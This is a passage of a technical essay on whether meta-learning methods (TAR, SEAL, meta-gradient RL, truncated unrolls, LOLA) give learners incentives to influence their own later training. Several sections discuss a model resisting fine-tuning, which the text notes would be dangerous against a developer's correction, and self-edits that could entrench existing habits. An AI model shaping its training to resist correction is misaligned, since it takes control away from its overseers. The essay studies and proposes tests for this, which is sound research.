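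A model can also be made to resist fine-tuning without an outer loop. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained from the start on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They may have resisted because they had learned less of the hazardous knowledge an attacker would try to recover. TAR, by contrast, specifically rewards weights for limiting what a later update can achieve. That property would be dangerous if the update were a developer's attempt to correct the model.

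### Whether the influence spreads

In all three systems, the designers wrote the influence they wanted into the outer objective:

| System | Inner step | Outer objective | What receives credit | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **End-to-end test-time training** | Gradient steps on the text so far | Predict the text well throughout | Initial weights | Parameter |
| **SEAL** | Fine-tuning on a self-edit | Answer questions or solve a puzzle afterwards | The tokens of the self-edit | Data |
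| **TAR** | Simulated harmful fine-tuning | Stay ignorant of hazardous material and competent elsewhere | Starting weights | Parameter, approximated |

SEAL's incentivized episode, in Carlsmith's sense, runs from when the model writes the self-edit to when the updated copy is tested, so it includes the update, as the designers intended. The forgetting on earlier passages falls outside the episode, so training neither rewarded nor punished this influence on later performance.

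The same gap could allow a more worrying kind of influence. A self-edit might contain accurate notes on a passage along with sentences that reinforce one of the model's existing habits. If those sentences didn't change the copy's answers to the questions, SEAL's reward would neither encourage nor discourage them.

There is some evidence that the rewarded behaviour carries over, but only to closely related situations. SEAL's training used updates on one passage at a time, but its self-edits also worked better when the researchers fine-tuned a model on 200 passages together. The task and prompt were still the same, and the prompt asked for implications of a passage without mentioning training. A model could earn every reward by learning to state facts clearly, without representing the fact that its text would change its weights. The prompt for the ARC puzzles, however, told the model that it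 was configuring a training pipeline.

The closest evidence for TAR is a test of whether its resistance spreads to harmless training. Tamirisa and colleagues took a model with the biosecurity safeguard and fine-tuned it on economics texts. The model could still learn this unrelated subject, as its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they warn that fine-tuning on data contaminated with hazardous material could damage the model's general performance, which might affect users with no harmful purpose.

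Zweiger and colleagues did not test whether a model seeks influence over its training outside the setting that rewarded it, and their results don't show that it does. To test this, researchers could ask a SEAL-trained model ordinary questions, tell it in half the cases that its answers will become training data, and check whether this changes the answers in ways that would favour its current behaviour. They would also need to compare it with a second model trained on equally many self-edits chosen without regard to reward, because a difference might otherwise come from practice at writing training data and not from the reward for the effects of that data.

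Such a test would matter more for a system that keeps its updates. Zweiger and colleagues envision agents that write a self-edit after an interaction and then use it to change their own weights. If the designer rewarded each self-edit only for performance on a test immediately afterwards, the agent would still have no incentive to influence anything after that test. If the reward also included success in later interactions, the agent could get more reward by writing self-edits that changed how it behaved in those interactions and how it wrote its next self-edits.

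## Meta-gradient reinforcement learning and which parameters gain the incentive

SEAL rewards the model that writes a useful self-edit. Meta-gradient reinforcement learning also rewards useful updates, but the reward trains meta-parameters, such as the discount factor, while the policy learns from an ordinary loss. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) developed the method in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* so that an agent could adjust its own definition of the return while learning a single task.

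### Update, measure, adjust

The algorithm repeats three steps, in which ψ stands for the meta-parameters:

1. Update the policy on some experience τ, so that θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, ψ).
2. Measure the performance J of the updated policy on further experience τ′.
3. Differentiate J with respect to ψ, and change ψ in the direction that improves it.

Here f is the whole inner update, for example the learning rate times a policy gradient. The chain rule gives

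dJ/dψ = (∂J/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂ψ).

The factor ∂J/∂θ′ measures how changes to the updated policy would affect its performance, and ∂θ′/∂ψ measures how a different ψ would have changed the updated policy. If we treat the starting parameters θ as constants, ∂θ′/∂ψ is ∂f/∂ψ.

Strictly speaking, θ also depends on ψ, because earlier updates used it. The full derivative is

dθ′/dψ = (I + ∂f/∂θ)(dθ/dψ) + ∂f/∂ψ.

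The first bracket is MAML's matrix I − ηH, generalized to any kind of update. Here it carries the outer gradient back through the starting parameters to earlier values of ψ. Xu and colleagues considered that the matrix required too much computation, so they replaced the bracket with a number between 0 and 1, which they set to 0 in their main experiments. Their outer gradient therefore goes back through only one update, but the credit would still go to ψ if it went back through more.

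The measurement in step 2 uses fixed reference values for the meta-parameters, because otherwise the outer loop could improve J by changing how J is measured. In a game with only positive rewards, for instance, a higher discount factor makes every return larger, even if the agent plays no better.

### One step with a learned discount factor

The game against one's own past shows which parameter gets which gradient. Let the policy's only parameter be c, its probability of cooperating, and let γ be the weight that the inner loss puts on the next round's reward. Cooperating costs 1/2 now and brings 1 in the next round, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the average inner update is

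c′ = c + 0.1(γ − 1/2).

Suppose c starts at 0.5 and γ at 0, so each round is its own episode. The update lowers c to c′ = 0.45. The outer loop scores the updated policy by its average reward over many rounds, which is c′/2 − 1/2. This average rises by 0.5 per unit of c′, and c′ rises by 0.1 per unit of γ, so the outer gradient for γ is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

| Parameter | Gradient | Value | Does the algorithm apply it? |
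|---|---|---|---|
| **c** | Inner | −0.50 | Yes |
| **c** | Outer | +0.50 | No |
| **γ** | Outer | +0.05 | Yes |

MAML would apply the middle row and push the policy towards cooperating. The meta-gradient algorithm doesn't, because it trains the discount factor to improve later performance but trains the policy only to increase the return that the inner loss defines.

However, the outer loop can change that definition. With an outer step size of 1, γ rises by 0.05 at every step. After ten steps, c has fallen to 0.225 and γ has reached 0.5. One step later γ is 0.55, and from then on the inner update raises c. The outer gradient never acts on c, but the policy now learns to cooperate because its return includes the next round. Blindness to later episodes requires, among other conditions, that returns don't cross the boundary between episodes, and this condition held at the start of training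 but failed later.

Whether this happens depends on the reference discount factor. If the outer loop counted only the current round, the outer gradient for γ would be −0.05, and γ would stay at 0. Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the outer objective could cover a longer horizon than the original problem, perhaps many episodes. A designer who wants short episodes would then have to cut off the inner return at every boundary, whatever the value of γ.

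### Results on Atari, and the same split in 2026

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari video games, training for 200 million frames on each. They scaled the scores against human play and reported the median over the games. Besides γ, they learned λ, which sets how much the return relies on actual rewards rather than on the critic's estimates. In these results, each test game began from a position in a human player's game:

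| Meta-parameters learned | Fixed or reference γ = 0.99 | Fixed or reference γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 144.4% | 211.9% |
| **λ** | 156.6% | 214.2% |
| **γ** | 233.2% | 267.9% |
| **γ and λ** | 221.6% | 292.9% |

The best of these scores was a record at the time. But changing the fixed discount factor by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 alone gained 67.5 points, so a comparison with the originally published setting overstates the outer loop's contribution. The advantage was also smaller when the test games were started a different way. Learning both meta-parameters then raised the median from 257.1% to 287.6%.

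The policy and the critic received the current γ as an input so they could adjust when it changed. Without this input, learning γ scored only 183%, lower than keeping it fixed. The policy could therefore react to a setting of its own training, and its behaviour produced the data that the outer loop used to compute the next γ. But the inner loss did not reward the policy for steering γ.

Cho, Choi and Hong (2026) split the credit in the same way in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. In their method, a coefficient sets how far each update follows the critic and how far it imitates the recorded actions. To adjust the coefficient, they make a trial update and differentiate through it, explicitly holding the starting policy fixed.

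In one version, Cho and colleagues also use two policies. One chooses the agent's actions, and the other supplies the next actions from which the critic computes its training targets. For the second policy, the outer loss penalizes a coefficient if the update it produces shifts those targets. The outer loop thus favors values of this meta-parameter that limit one of its effects on later training. The average score over 15 simulated walking and maze tasks was 83.0, compared with 61.2 for the algorithm this version modifies, though the gain reflects both the second policy and the learned coefficients. For another algorithm, whose critic already learned independently of the policy, they learned a single coefficient, and the average rose from 69.3 to 73.5.

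### Shared layers

The split requires the policy and the meta-parameters to be separate numbers. Suppose a single network produces both c and γ, and increasing one of its weights raises both equally. The outer gradient for this weight is 0.5 through c and 0.05 through γ. A stop-gradient can remove the part through c, but the remaining 0.05, meant only for γ, still raises the weight and so changes the policy by raising c. With an outer step size of 1, this rise in c would exactly cancel the fall of 0.05 that the inner update causes. An outer loop that copies whole agents and keeps the best has no such separation, because it selects the policy's weights along with everything else.

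*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which three "heads" share many layers but have separate meta-parameters. Each head has its own policy and critic, and only one head acts. Each head also has an inner loss with six learned meta-parameters, including a discount factor and the weights of the loss terms. All three inner losses train the shared layers, while the outer loss scores only the acting head. The outer gradient therefore adjusts the other heads' meta-parameters according to how they shape the features that the acting policy uses, but it does not change the shared layers directly. The outer loss also penalizes meta-parameters for changing the policy too much in one update.

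This agent reached a median of 364% on the 57 Atari games, compared with 243% for the baseline, averaged over three runs per game. Scores rose as Zahavy and colleagues let the algorithm tune more meta-parameters. The acting head's discount factor tended to settle at the reference value of 0.995, while the other heads' discount factors often fell below it.

Meta-parameters can strongly influence a policy without sharing any weights with it. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) used a separate "question network" to set what an agent learned to predict. In their most demanding test, the layers that turn observations into features learned only from these predictions, not from the main task, so the question network determined which features the policy had to work with. The agent learned the main task using these features, which worked better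 than features from popular hand-designed prediction tasks.

### Rewards learned for their effect on learning

An intrinsic reward is one that the training algorithm adds to the reward from the task. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) showed that meta-gradients can train the function that produces it. The policy learns from the sum of the two rewards, and the outer loop adjusts the intrinsic reward so that the updated policy earns more reward from the task. This improved learning in all 15 Atari games tested and in four of five simulated robot tasks. Xu and colleagues object that the method uses the same samples to update the policy and then to measure the result, so chance events can affect both in the same way.

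Suppose γ in the game is fixed at 0 and the policy gets a learned bonus b for cooperating. The inner derivative is now b − 1/2, so b has the same outer gradient as γ had, 0.05. Once b exceeds 1/2, the policy learns to cooperate, although its return includes only the current round. Someone who checked the inner loop would find that neither the returns nor the critic crossed the boundary between episodes.

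This resembles Carlsmith's example of the supervisor who rewards the agent based on a forecast. The outer loop learns from rewards that have already arrived and turns them into a bonus that the policy receives immediately. The policy gets the bonus for a type of behaviour, whether or not the later benefit follows. If the rules changed so that cooperating no longer helped the next round, the policy would still receive the bonus for cooperating until the outer loop reduced it.

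The later benefit may also come through training. For the robot cook, a bonus for opening unfamiliar cupboards could produce better data for the next update. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes intrinsic rewards that depend on the agent's lifetime history and that the outer loop trains for their long-term effect on the agent's learning. A policy trained on such a reward can get immediate credit for behaviour that makes its later training more effective. It only has to learn which behaviour earns the bonus, and it can do that without any knowledge of training. But knowledge of training might help a policy predict the bonus more accurately, and the inner loss would then reinforce that knowledge.

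### Meta-parameters that affect the training data

Some meta-parameters also affect which data the agent collects. One is the entropy temperature, which sets how large a bonus the policy gets for acting randomly. Randomness makes the agent try more actions, but too much of it keeps the agent from using what it has learned. *Meta-SAC* (Wang and Ni, 2020) learns the temperature with a meta-gradient. Its outer loss uses the critic to estimate how good the updated policy's actions are in the states where episodes begin, with the policy's randomness removed.

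A higher temperature would make the agent's later experience more varied, but this outer loss is computed on the updated policy before that policy has collected any data. The temperature therefore gets no credit for its effect on later data, just as the policy got no credit for its effect on data in the original MAML code. Randomness still affects the outer loss indirectly, because the critic's estimates include the bonuses for it. Wang and Ni tested their method on four simulated bodies. On the humanoid, the most difficult, its final return was 10% higher than that of the alternatives. On the other three, it did about as well as an existing automatic method and slightly worse than a temperature chosen for each task by search. The learned temperature generally fell almost to zero late in training.

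To credit the temperature for better data, the outer loop would need an extra term like E-MAML's. The incentive to influence training would then apply to a single number, which can affect training less than a network that chooses actions can. Zahavy and colleagues tried two versions of their agent in which the other heads also acted, so that those heads' learned losses would affect the data, but neither worked well. In MAME, the parameters with the incentive are the policy that collects the data, so separating them from the policy that carries out the task moves the incentive from one policy to another.

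### Discovered update rules

An outer loop can also learn most of the inner loss from scratch. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) replaced the return with the output of a neural network. Their algorithm, FRODO, feeds this network a stretch of experience, and the network outputs the learning target for the policy and the critic. After five inner updates, FRODO evaluates the agent on later experience with a standard loss and uses the outer gradient to update the network that produces the targets.

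In a test called Catch, the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling pellet and gets a reward only at the end. The inner loop used just three moves at a time, while the outer loss used the full return. An agent that looks only three moves ahead can't play Catch perfectly, but FRODO learned to play perfectly on average over ten runs. Its target network had learned to use the critic's predictions of what would happen after the three moves. This was useful because the reward belonged to the same episode. If the outer return continued into the next episode, the network could learn to carry value across the boundary in the same way, even if the inner loop used only short stretches.

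On the 57 Atari games, FRODO learned slowly at first but eventually overtook the baseline in a run of 16 billion frames, 80 times as many as in the 2018 experiments. It worked much better with an added term that favoured consistent targets, where each target equals the next reward plus the discounted next target. In an analysis of eight games, the learned targets varied during training and differed clearly from the standard return, except in Pong.

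FRODO learns a new objective for every agent, but an outer loop can also train one rule on many problems and then freeze it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) learned an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict. According to the survey *Meta-Policy Gradients*, the rule was learned on toy problems such as grid worlds, but on Atari it worked almost as well as DQN, a hand-tuned algorithm.

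In 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much stronger rule in *Nature*. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) summarizes the results. The rule, Disco57, scored an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier rules designed by people. It also worked on benchmarks not used to discover it, including ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack. Another rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and did even better.

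During discovery, the credit for later performance goes to the parameters of the rule. An agent that later trains with the frozen rule has no outer loop, but it inherits whatever the outer loop built into the rule. This is hard to identify because the rule is a neural network, not a formula with a visible return. Google DeepMind's project page, *disco rl*, describes predictions about events at moderate distances in the future, including large rewards and the randomness of the policy's own later choices. A rule can use such predictions without rewarding the agent for changing what they describe. Researchers could check more directly with the game against one's own past, by training a new agent with the frozen rule and marking each round as a separate episode. If the agent reliably learned to cooperate, the rule would be favouring behaviour whose benefit comes only in the next episode.

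## How far a truncated unroll looks ahead

Xu and colleagues passed their outer gradient back through one update, and FRODO passed it back through five, but a full training run can contain millions. The gradient through such a short unroll can only give a learner an incentive to influence those few updates, but later results can reach the outer loop in other ways.

### Many updates as one computation

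To unroll K updates, the software records them as a single long computation from the starting parameters θ₀ to the final ones, then works backwards through it. Suppose every update uses the same meta-parameter ψ. After three updates, the derivative of the final parameters is

dθ₃/dψ = D₃ + A₃D₂ + A₃A₂D₁.

Here Dₜ is the direct effect of ψ on update t, and Aₜ is the matrix I − ηH for that update. The effect on the first update passes through all the later ones, so each additional update multiplies it by another matrix.

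Such products can shrink or grow very quickly, making the gradient vanish or explode. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 gives a factor of 0.9, and a hundred of these multiply to about 0.00003. A curvature of −1 gives a factor of 1.1, and a hundred of these multiply to about 14,000. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, add that long unrolls can make the outer loss nearly discontinuous, so that a tiny change in ψ leads to a very different result.

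Memory is another obstacle. Working backwards requires the parameters from every step, so, as Veeriah and colleagues note, K updates require K stored copies. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the TAR experiments, at two bytes per parameter, 64 copies would fill about a terabyte. The software can store fewer copies and recompute the rest, but this takes longer. It can also work forwards, updating the derivative dθ/dψ alongside the parameters. This needs no old copies, but the derivative has one entry for every pair of a parameter and a meta-parameter, which is practical for a single learning rate but not for a network of meta-parameters.

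Designers therefore usually truncate the unroll. They divide training into windows of K updates and treat the parameters at the start of each window as constants, which discards every product that crosses a boundary between windows. With windows of three updates, for example, performance after the sixth update still affects ψ, but only through the use of ψ in updates four to six.

### A payoff after the sixth update

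A one-parameter example shows what this can do. The inner loss is θ²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1, so each update multiplies θ by 0.9. The outer loop chooses the starting value θ₀, as in MAML. A positive θ costs 0.1θ after each of the first five updates and earns 2θ after the sixth. The derivative of the total score with respect to θ₀ depends on the length of the unroll:

| Updates unrolled | Derivative |
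|---|---|
| **1** | −0.09 |
| **3** | −0.24 |
| **5** | −0.37 |
| **6** | +0.69 |

With an unroll of K = 3 updates, the outer loop lowers θ₀, although raising it would improve the total. More outer training doesn't help, because the calculation leaves out the benefit of raising θ₀. Lengthening the unroll to five updates makes the derivative more negative, so a designer who tried both might wrongly expect an even longer unroll to confirm the result.

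Vicol and colleagues ran a test with the same property, in which short unrolls give the wrong sign for the gradient of a single parameter. Truncated training failed to converge with unrolls of 1 and 10 steps, and needed 100-step unrolls to move in the right direction.

### Why short horizons favour small learning rates

The delayed payoff in this example is artificial, but short unrolls also distort ordinary choices such as the learning rate. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* using a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Its minimum moves randomly around a fixed point from step to step, which imitates minibatch noise.

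The learner soon gets close to the minimum in the steep directions, and from then on its steps there mostly follow the noise. A lower learning rate reduces these fluctuations almost immediately, but it slows progress in the shallow directions, where the learner still has a long way to go.

Suppose there is one direction of each kind. The steep one has curvature 1, and its minimum moves with a variance of 1. The shallow one has curvature 0.01 and no noise, and the learner is 10 units from its minimum. After a long period at a learning rate of 0.5, the fluctuations in the steep direction have settled. The table compares keeping this rate with lowering it to 0.1, leaving out the part of the expected loss that no learning rate can remove:

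| Steps ahead | Loss at rate 0.5 | Loss at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.662 | 0.639 |
| **10** | 0.619 | 0.533 |
| **200** | 0.234 | 0.361 |

An outer loop selects the lower rate if it measures the loss after 1 or 10 steps, and the higher rate if it measures the loss after 200. Keeping the high rate for most of the run and lowering it near the end would be better still.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. When they chose the learning rate and momentum (a setting that carries part of each step into the next) to minimize the loss after the next step, the loss after 250 steps was 63.86. The best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for step 250 reached 4.25. The bias needs both noise and unequal curvatures. For plain SGD on a noisy quadratic with a single direction, they prove that the best learning rate for the next step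 is also the best in the long run.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits with a learning rate that decayed over time. The outer loop tuned the initial rate and how steeply it decayed. The tuned decay exponent was more than a hundred times larger with a horizon of 100 steps than with one of 20,000. After 20,000 steps of training, the final training loss was over a thousand times higher with the schedule tuned at the 100-step horizon than with the schedule tuned at the full horizon. The difference in classification error was smaller, but the short-horizon schedule still left the network severely undertrained. They gave the outer loop far more computation than would be practical so that they could attribute a poor result to its objective rather than to incomplete optimization.

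Another experiment adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead. The rate quickly fell to very small values, whatever its starting point. Using the same minibatch for all five steps was meant to remove the noise, but the rate then became too large and training was unstable. A short lookahead is not a fault if the learner will take only a few steps, as in MAML's usual applications.

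### When a longer horizon helps

Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) tested how much this bias matters in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. They tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of small networks. One version differentiated through the last five updates. The other differentiated through the whole run, which they shortened to 200 updates, or 1,000 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. These are the average test losses, which are comparable only within a row:

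| Data set | Five updates | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| **UCI Energy** | 30 | 14 |
| **UCI Power** | 100 | 49 |
| **Kin8nm (× 1,000)** | 52 | 32 |
| **Fashion-MNIST** | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The longer horizon helped greatly on the first three data sets, which are simple regression problems, and made no difference on Fashion-MNIST. Clarke and colleagues speculate that the simple problems resemble Wu's quadratic more closely. On harder problems, an outer loop may get stuck in similarly good local optima regardless of its horizon.

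The full-horizon version also restarted training after each adjustment, so it used 30 to 50 times as much computation. Many rough adjustments can work better than a few accurate ones. When Clarke and colleagues ran UCI Energy at its normal length of 4,000 updates, the full-horizon version adjusted the settings only 30 times and had an average loss of 5.2, while the five-update version adjusted them 400 times and had an average loss of 0.93.

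Veeriah and colleagues found that an unroll can also be too long. In a grid world where an agent had to collect two objects in order, their question network was useless with unrolls of one or two updates, and longer unrolls generally worked better. But 50 updates gave worse results than 25, and they suspect noisier gradients were the cause.

### Reaching past the unroll

Several methods extend the horizon without storing and differentiating through every update. The simplest, used by Xu and colleagues, replaces the matrix A with a number between 0 and 1. The survey *Meta-Policy Gradients* describes this number as a decay factor that exponentially reduces the influence of earlier updates. With a factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is about ten updates, since the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. Effects far ahead still count, but their weight may be too small to give the derivative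 the right sign. In the example with θ, replacing the true factor of 0.9 with a decay of 0.5 gives a derivative of −0.07 over all six updates, which still has the wrong sign.

In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) unroll K updates as usual, then let the learner train for L more. The resulting learner is the target, and the outer loop adjusts ψ so that the learner gets closer to it within the first K updates. A stop-gradient on the target prevents differentiation through the L extra updates. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* describes the method as encouraging the learner to reach the target policy in fewer steps.

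Flennerhag and colleagues started from the agent of Zahavy and colleagues, and their own implementation of it had a median score of about 350% on the 57 Atari games. With K = 1, a target one step ahead raised the median to about 500%, and one four steps ahead raised it to about 610%, although they also changed a limit on gradient size for the four-step target. They attribute about 30% of the total improvement to the more distant target and the rest to better-behaved outer gradients. The outer loop could degenerate when the learned update rule alone produced the target, so they made the final step of each target an ordinary gradient step on the task.

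The target draws on K + L updates, but it indicates only where training is heading, not how much reward the learner will eventually earn. The outer loop gets credit only for speeding up the first K updates, not for changing the L that follow. Still, ψ is tuned using information from more updates than the software differentiates through. In one experiment, Flennerhag and colleagues tuned an agent's rate of random actions without differentiating through any updates.

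Vicol and colleagues' method, persistent evolution strategies, does not compute derivatives. Ordinary evolution strategies add random noise to the meta-parameters, run the learner, and shift the meta-parameters towards the noise that gave better results. If each run covers only one short window, this has the same bias as truncated differentiation. Vicol and colleagues instead keep many copies of the learner running from window to window and add fresh noise to each copy's meta-parameters in every window. They multiply each window's loss by the sum of all the noise that the copy has received so far, so the update can account for the effect of noise in the first window on the loss in the fiftieth.

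"Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies" proves that its method gives the right gradient on average for a smoothed version of the loss. The method's horizon is the whole run, even though the meta-parameters can change after every window. In an experiment that trained a learned optimizer over 1,000 inner steps in windows of four, the persistent method reached lower losses than the truncated one and gave more consistent results. However, its gradient estimates are noisy, and the noise can grow with the number of windows. Changing the meta-parameters during a run also makes the information accumulated from earlier windows slightly out of date.

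Implicit differentiation ignores the path of training altogether. Clarke and colleagues assume that training has converged, so the gradient of the training loss is zero. If ψ changes slightly, the parameters must move so that the gradient stays at zero, which gives

dθ*/dψ = −H⁻¹C,

where θ* is the resting point, H is the Hessian there, and C describes how ψ changes the gradient. In principle the horizon is infinite, but the formula gives no credit to anything that affects only the path, such as the starting parameters in a problem with one minimum.

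Inverting H takes too much computation for a large network, so Clarke and colleagues replace the inverse with a sum of powers of I − ηH, all computed at the current parameters. Each extra power adds roughly one update to the horizon. If the inner loss is (θ − ψ)²/2, θ settles at ψ, so a change in ψ eventually moves θ by the same amount. With a learning rate η of 0.1, five terms of the sum capture only 0.41 of that movement, the same as five unrolled updates. On UCI Energy, the five-term approximation did about as well as exact differentiation through five updates.

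*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes exact derivatives through an entire training and evaluation routine, so the horizon is the whole run. For standard routines, these gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. The paper's remedy is to redesign the training routine to be "metasmooth", meaning that its outcome responds smoothly to the quantities being tuned.

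### Whether a small K limits the incentive

These papers don't address whether a short unroll limits cross-episode incentives, so the answer here is inferred from their formulas. If the outer loop uses only rewards from the K unrolled updates, nothing after them can affect its gradient. Parameters then get no credit for weakening a later update or producing better data for it. Like a first-order policy gradient, the outer gradient discourages such influence only if the influence lowers earlier rewards that the gradient includes, as it does for θ₀ with K = 3.

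However, K counts updates, not episodes or days. If a company retrains an assistant once a month on that month's conversations, three updates cover three months. Many episodes can also follow a single update before the outer loop measures the result, which is how a one-update outer gradient for the discount factor could lead to cooperation in the game against one's own past.

A value function can extend the horizon beyond the unrolled updates. Suppose the outer loop in the example unrolls three updates and then adds a critic's estimate of the score still to come. An accurate critic would estimate that each unit of θ₃ adds 1.29 to that score, because two small losses and one large gain remain. A unit of θ₀ becomes 0.729 units of θ₃, so the estimate adds 0.94 to the derivative. The total is +0.69, the same as with six updates unrolled.

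A critic can extend the lookahead beyond K updates only if it receives θ, or something that reveals θ, and its training targets include rewards from after later updates. Most critics receive only the state of the environment. But Xu and colleagues gave their critic the current discount factor as an input, and an agent's recent behaviour could also reveal much about its parameters. A designer who wants K to be a firm limit therefore has to check both what the critic receives and what it predicts.

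Later effects can also influence a truncated unroll when people act now on what they expect to happen. Suppose a news site's outer loop scores its recommender on how many annual subscriptions are sold this week. Readers subscribe partly because they expect to enjoy the site all year, so a single update is enough to credit the recommender for shaping their expectations about the next twelve months. This resembles Carlsmith's supervisor who rewards forecasts, except that here the readers do the forecasting.

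Persistent evolution strategies give a policy credit for effects that reach later training windows through the state of the environment. Vicol and colleagues tested the method on a simulated swimming task, dividing each episode into short windows and carrying the environment's state from one window to the next. It did about as well as evolution strategies applied to full episodes, while truncated evolution strategies failed. If the state also carried over between episodes, the same calculation would assign credit across episodes.

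The game confirms this. If each window is one round and the noise is added directly to the probability of cooperating, truncated evolution strategies estimate a derivative of −1/2, because the noise in this round affects only this round's reward. The persistent method also counts the previous round's noise, which adds 1 to the estimate and makes it +1/2. The agent then learns to cooperate, even though the window is one round, the discount factor is 0 and the method doesn't differentiate through any update.

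A second outer loop above the first can have the same effect. Researchers often choose K by comparing results at the end of training, so the horizon for that choice is the whole run. A single number offers little room for influence, but some outer loops compare and copy whole learners, including their weights. For example, Clarke and colleagues also ran their five-step method inside population-based training, which compared and copied learners every 100 updates.

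Researchers could measure the effective horizon of a complete system by changing when the game delivers its rewards. Cooperating would still reduce an agent's reward by 1/2 immediately, but the extra 1 would arrive only after a chosen number of updates. If agents kept learning to cooperate when the delay was longer than K, something other than the unrolled gradient would be linking cooperation to the delayed reward. Researchers could then remove the critic, the persistent world state and any selection between learners, one at a time, to find the source.

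## LOLA and other methods that shape another learner's updates

The outer gradients described so far all pass through a learner's own updates. When two learners train together, each one's actions become part of the other's training data, so each can also influence what the other learns. Opponent shaping means choosing a policy partly for this influence, whether the other learner is a rival or a partner. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. It is built around a derivative of the other player's next update.

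### Three terms in one gradient

Suppose the first player has a parameter x and the second a parameter y, with losses L₁(x, y) and L₂(x, y). A naive learner follows the slope of its own loss and treats the other player as fixed. A LOLA player expects the other to take a naive step,

Δy = −η ∂L₂/∂y,

and tries to lower the loss it will have afterwards, L₁(x, y + Δy). If the step is small, this loss is approximately L₁ + Δy(∂L₁/∂y). Its derivative with respect to x has three terms:

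| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive gradient** | ∂L₁/∂x | The effect of x on L₁ with y fixed |
| **Anticipation** | (∂²L₁/∂x∂y)Δy | How the expected step changes that effect |
| **Shaping** | −η(∂²L₂/∂x∂y)(∂L₁/∂y) | How x changes the step, and what that is worth to the first player |

Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term to focus on shaping. An older method, LookAhead, keeps the anticipation term and drops the shaping term, which is equivalent to putting a stop-gradient on Δy. A LookAhead player predicts the other's step, but its gradient ignores its own influence on that step. The interaction term in plain gradient descent contains the same derivatives as the anticipation term, so it doesn't reward shaping either.

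### One update on a tandem

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, describe a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. They push on their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

The riders move together only if their forces roughly cancel, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards.

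Suppose x and y both start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first rider's naive gradient is 2(x + y) − 2 = 2. The second rider has the same naive gradient, so the first expects y to change by −0.2. Both mixed second derivatives are 2, which makes the anticipation term 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4. L₁ has a slope of 4 in y, so the shaping term is −0.1 × 2 × 4 = −0.8.

| Method | Gradient | New x |
|---|---|---|
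| **Naive learning** | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| **LookAhead** | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| **LOLA without anticipation (the original)** | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| **LOLA with all three terms** | 0.8 | 0.92 |

All four methods reduce x, but a LOLA rider reduces it less, because pushing harder makes the other rider's update ease off more.

### Tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a prisoner's dilemma with two separate players and many rounds. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96. One version computed gradients exactly, and another estimated them from sampled play. These are the results of 50 training runs:

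| Learners | Gradient | Tit-for-tat | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two naive** | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| **Two LOLA** | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| **Two naive** | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| **Two LOLA** | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 |

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The percentages are only a rough guide, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had really cooperated in this way, their average reward would have been about −1.8. The rewards show more clearly that naive learners almost always defected while LOLA learners mostly cooperated.

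The reward table shows why. A player's reward is −2, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose player A cooperates with probability p after B has cooperated and q after B has defected. If B's own choices don't depend on A's, cooperating once more changes B's discounted reward by

−1 + 2γ(p − q).

With γ at 0.96, B gains from cooperating once p − q exceeds 0.52. A's naive gradient lowers both p and q, because cooperating lowers A's own payoff and B doesn't react within the episode. The shaping term accounts for how p and q affect B's next update. Raising p or lowering q pushes that update towards cooperation, and A gains 2 each time B cooperates. The shaping term therefore raises p and lowers q, which moves A towards tit-for-tat.

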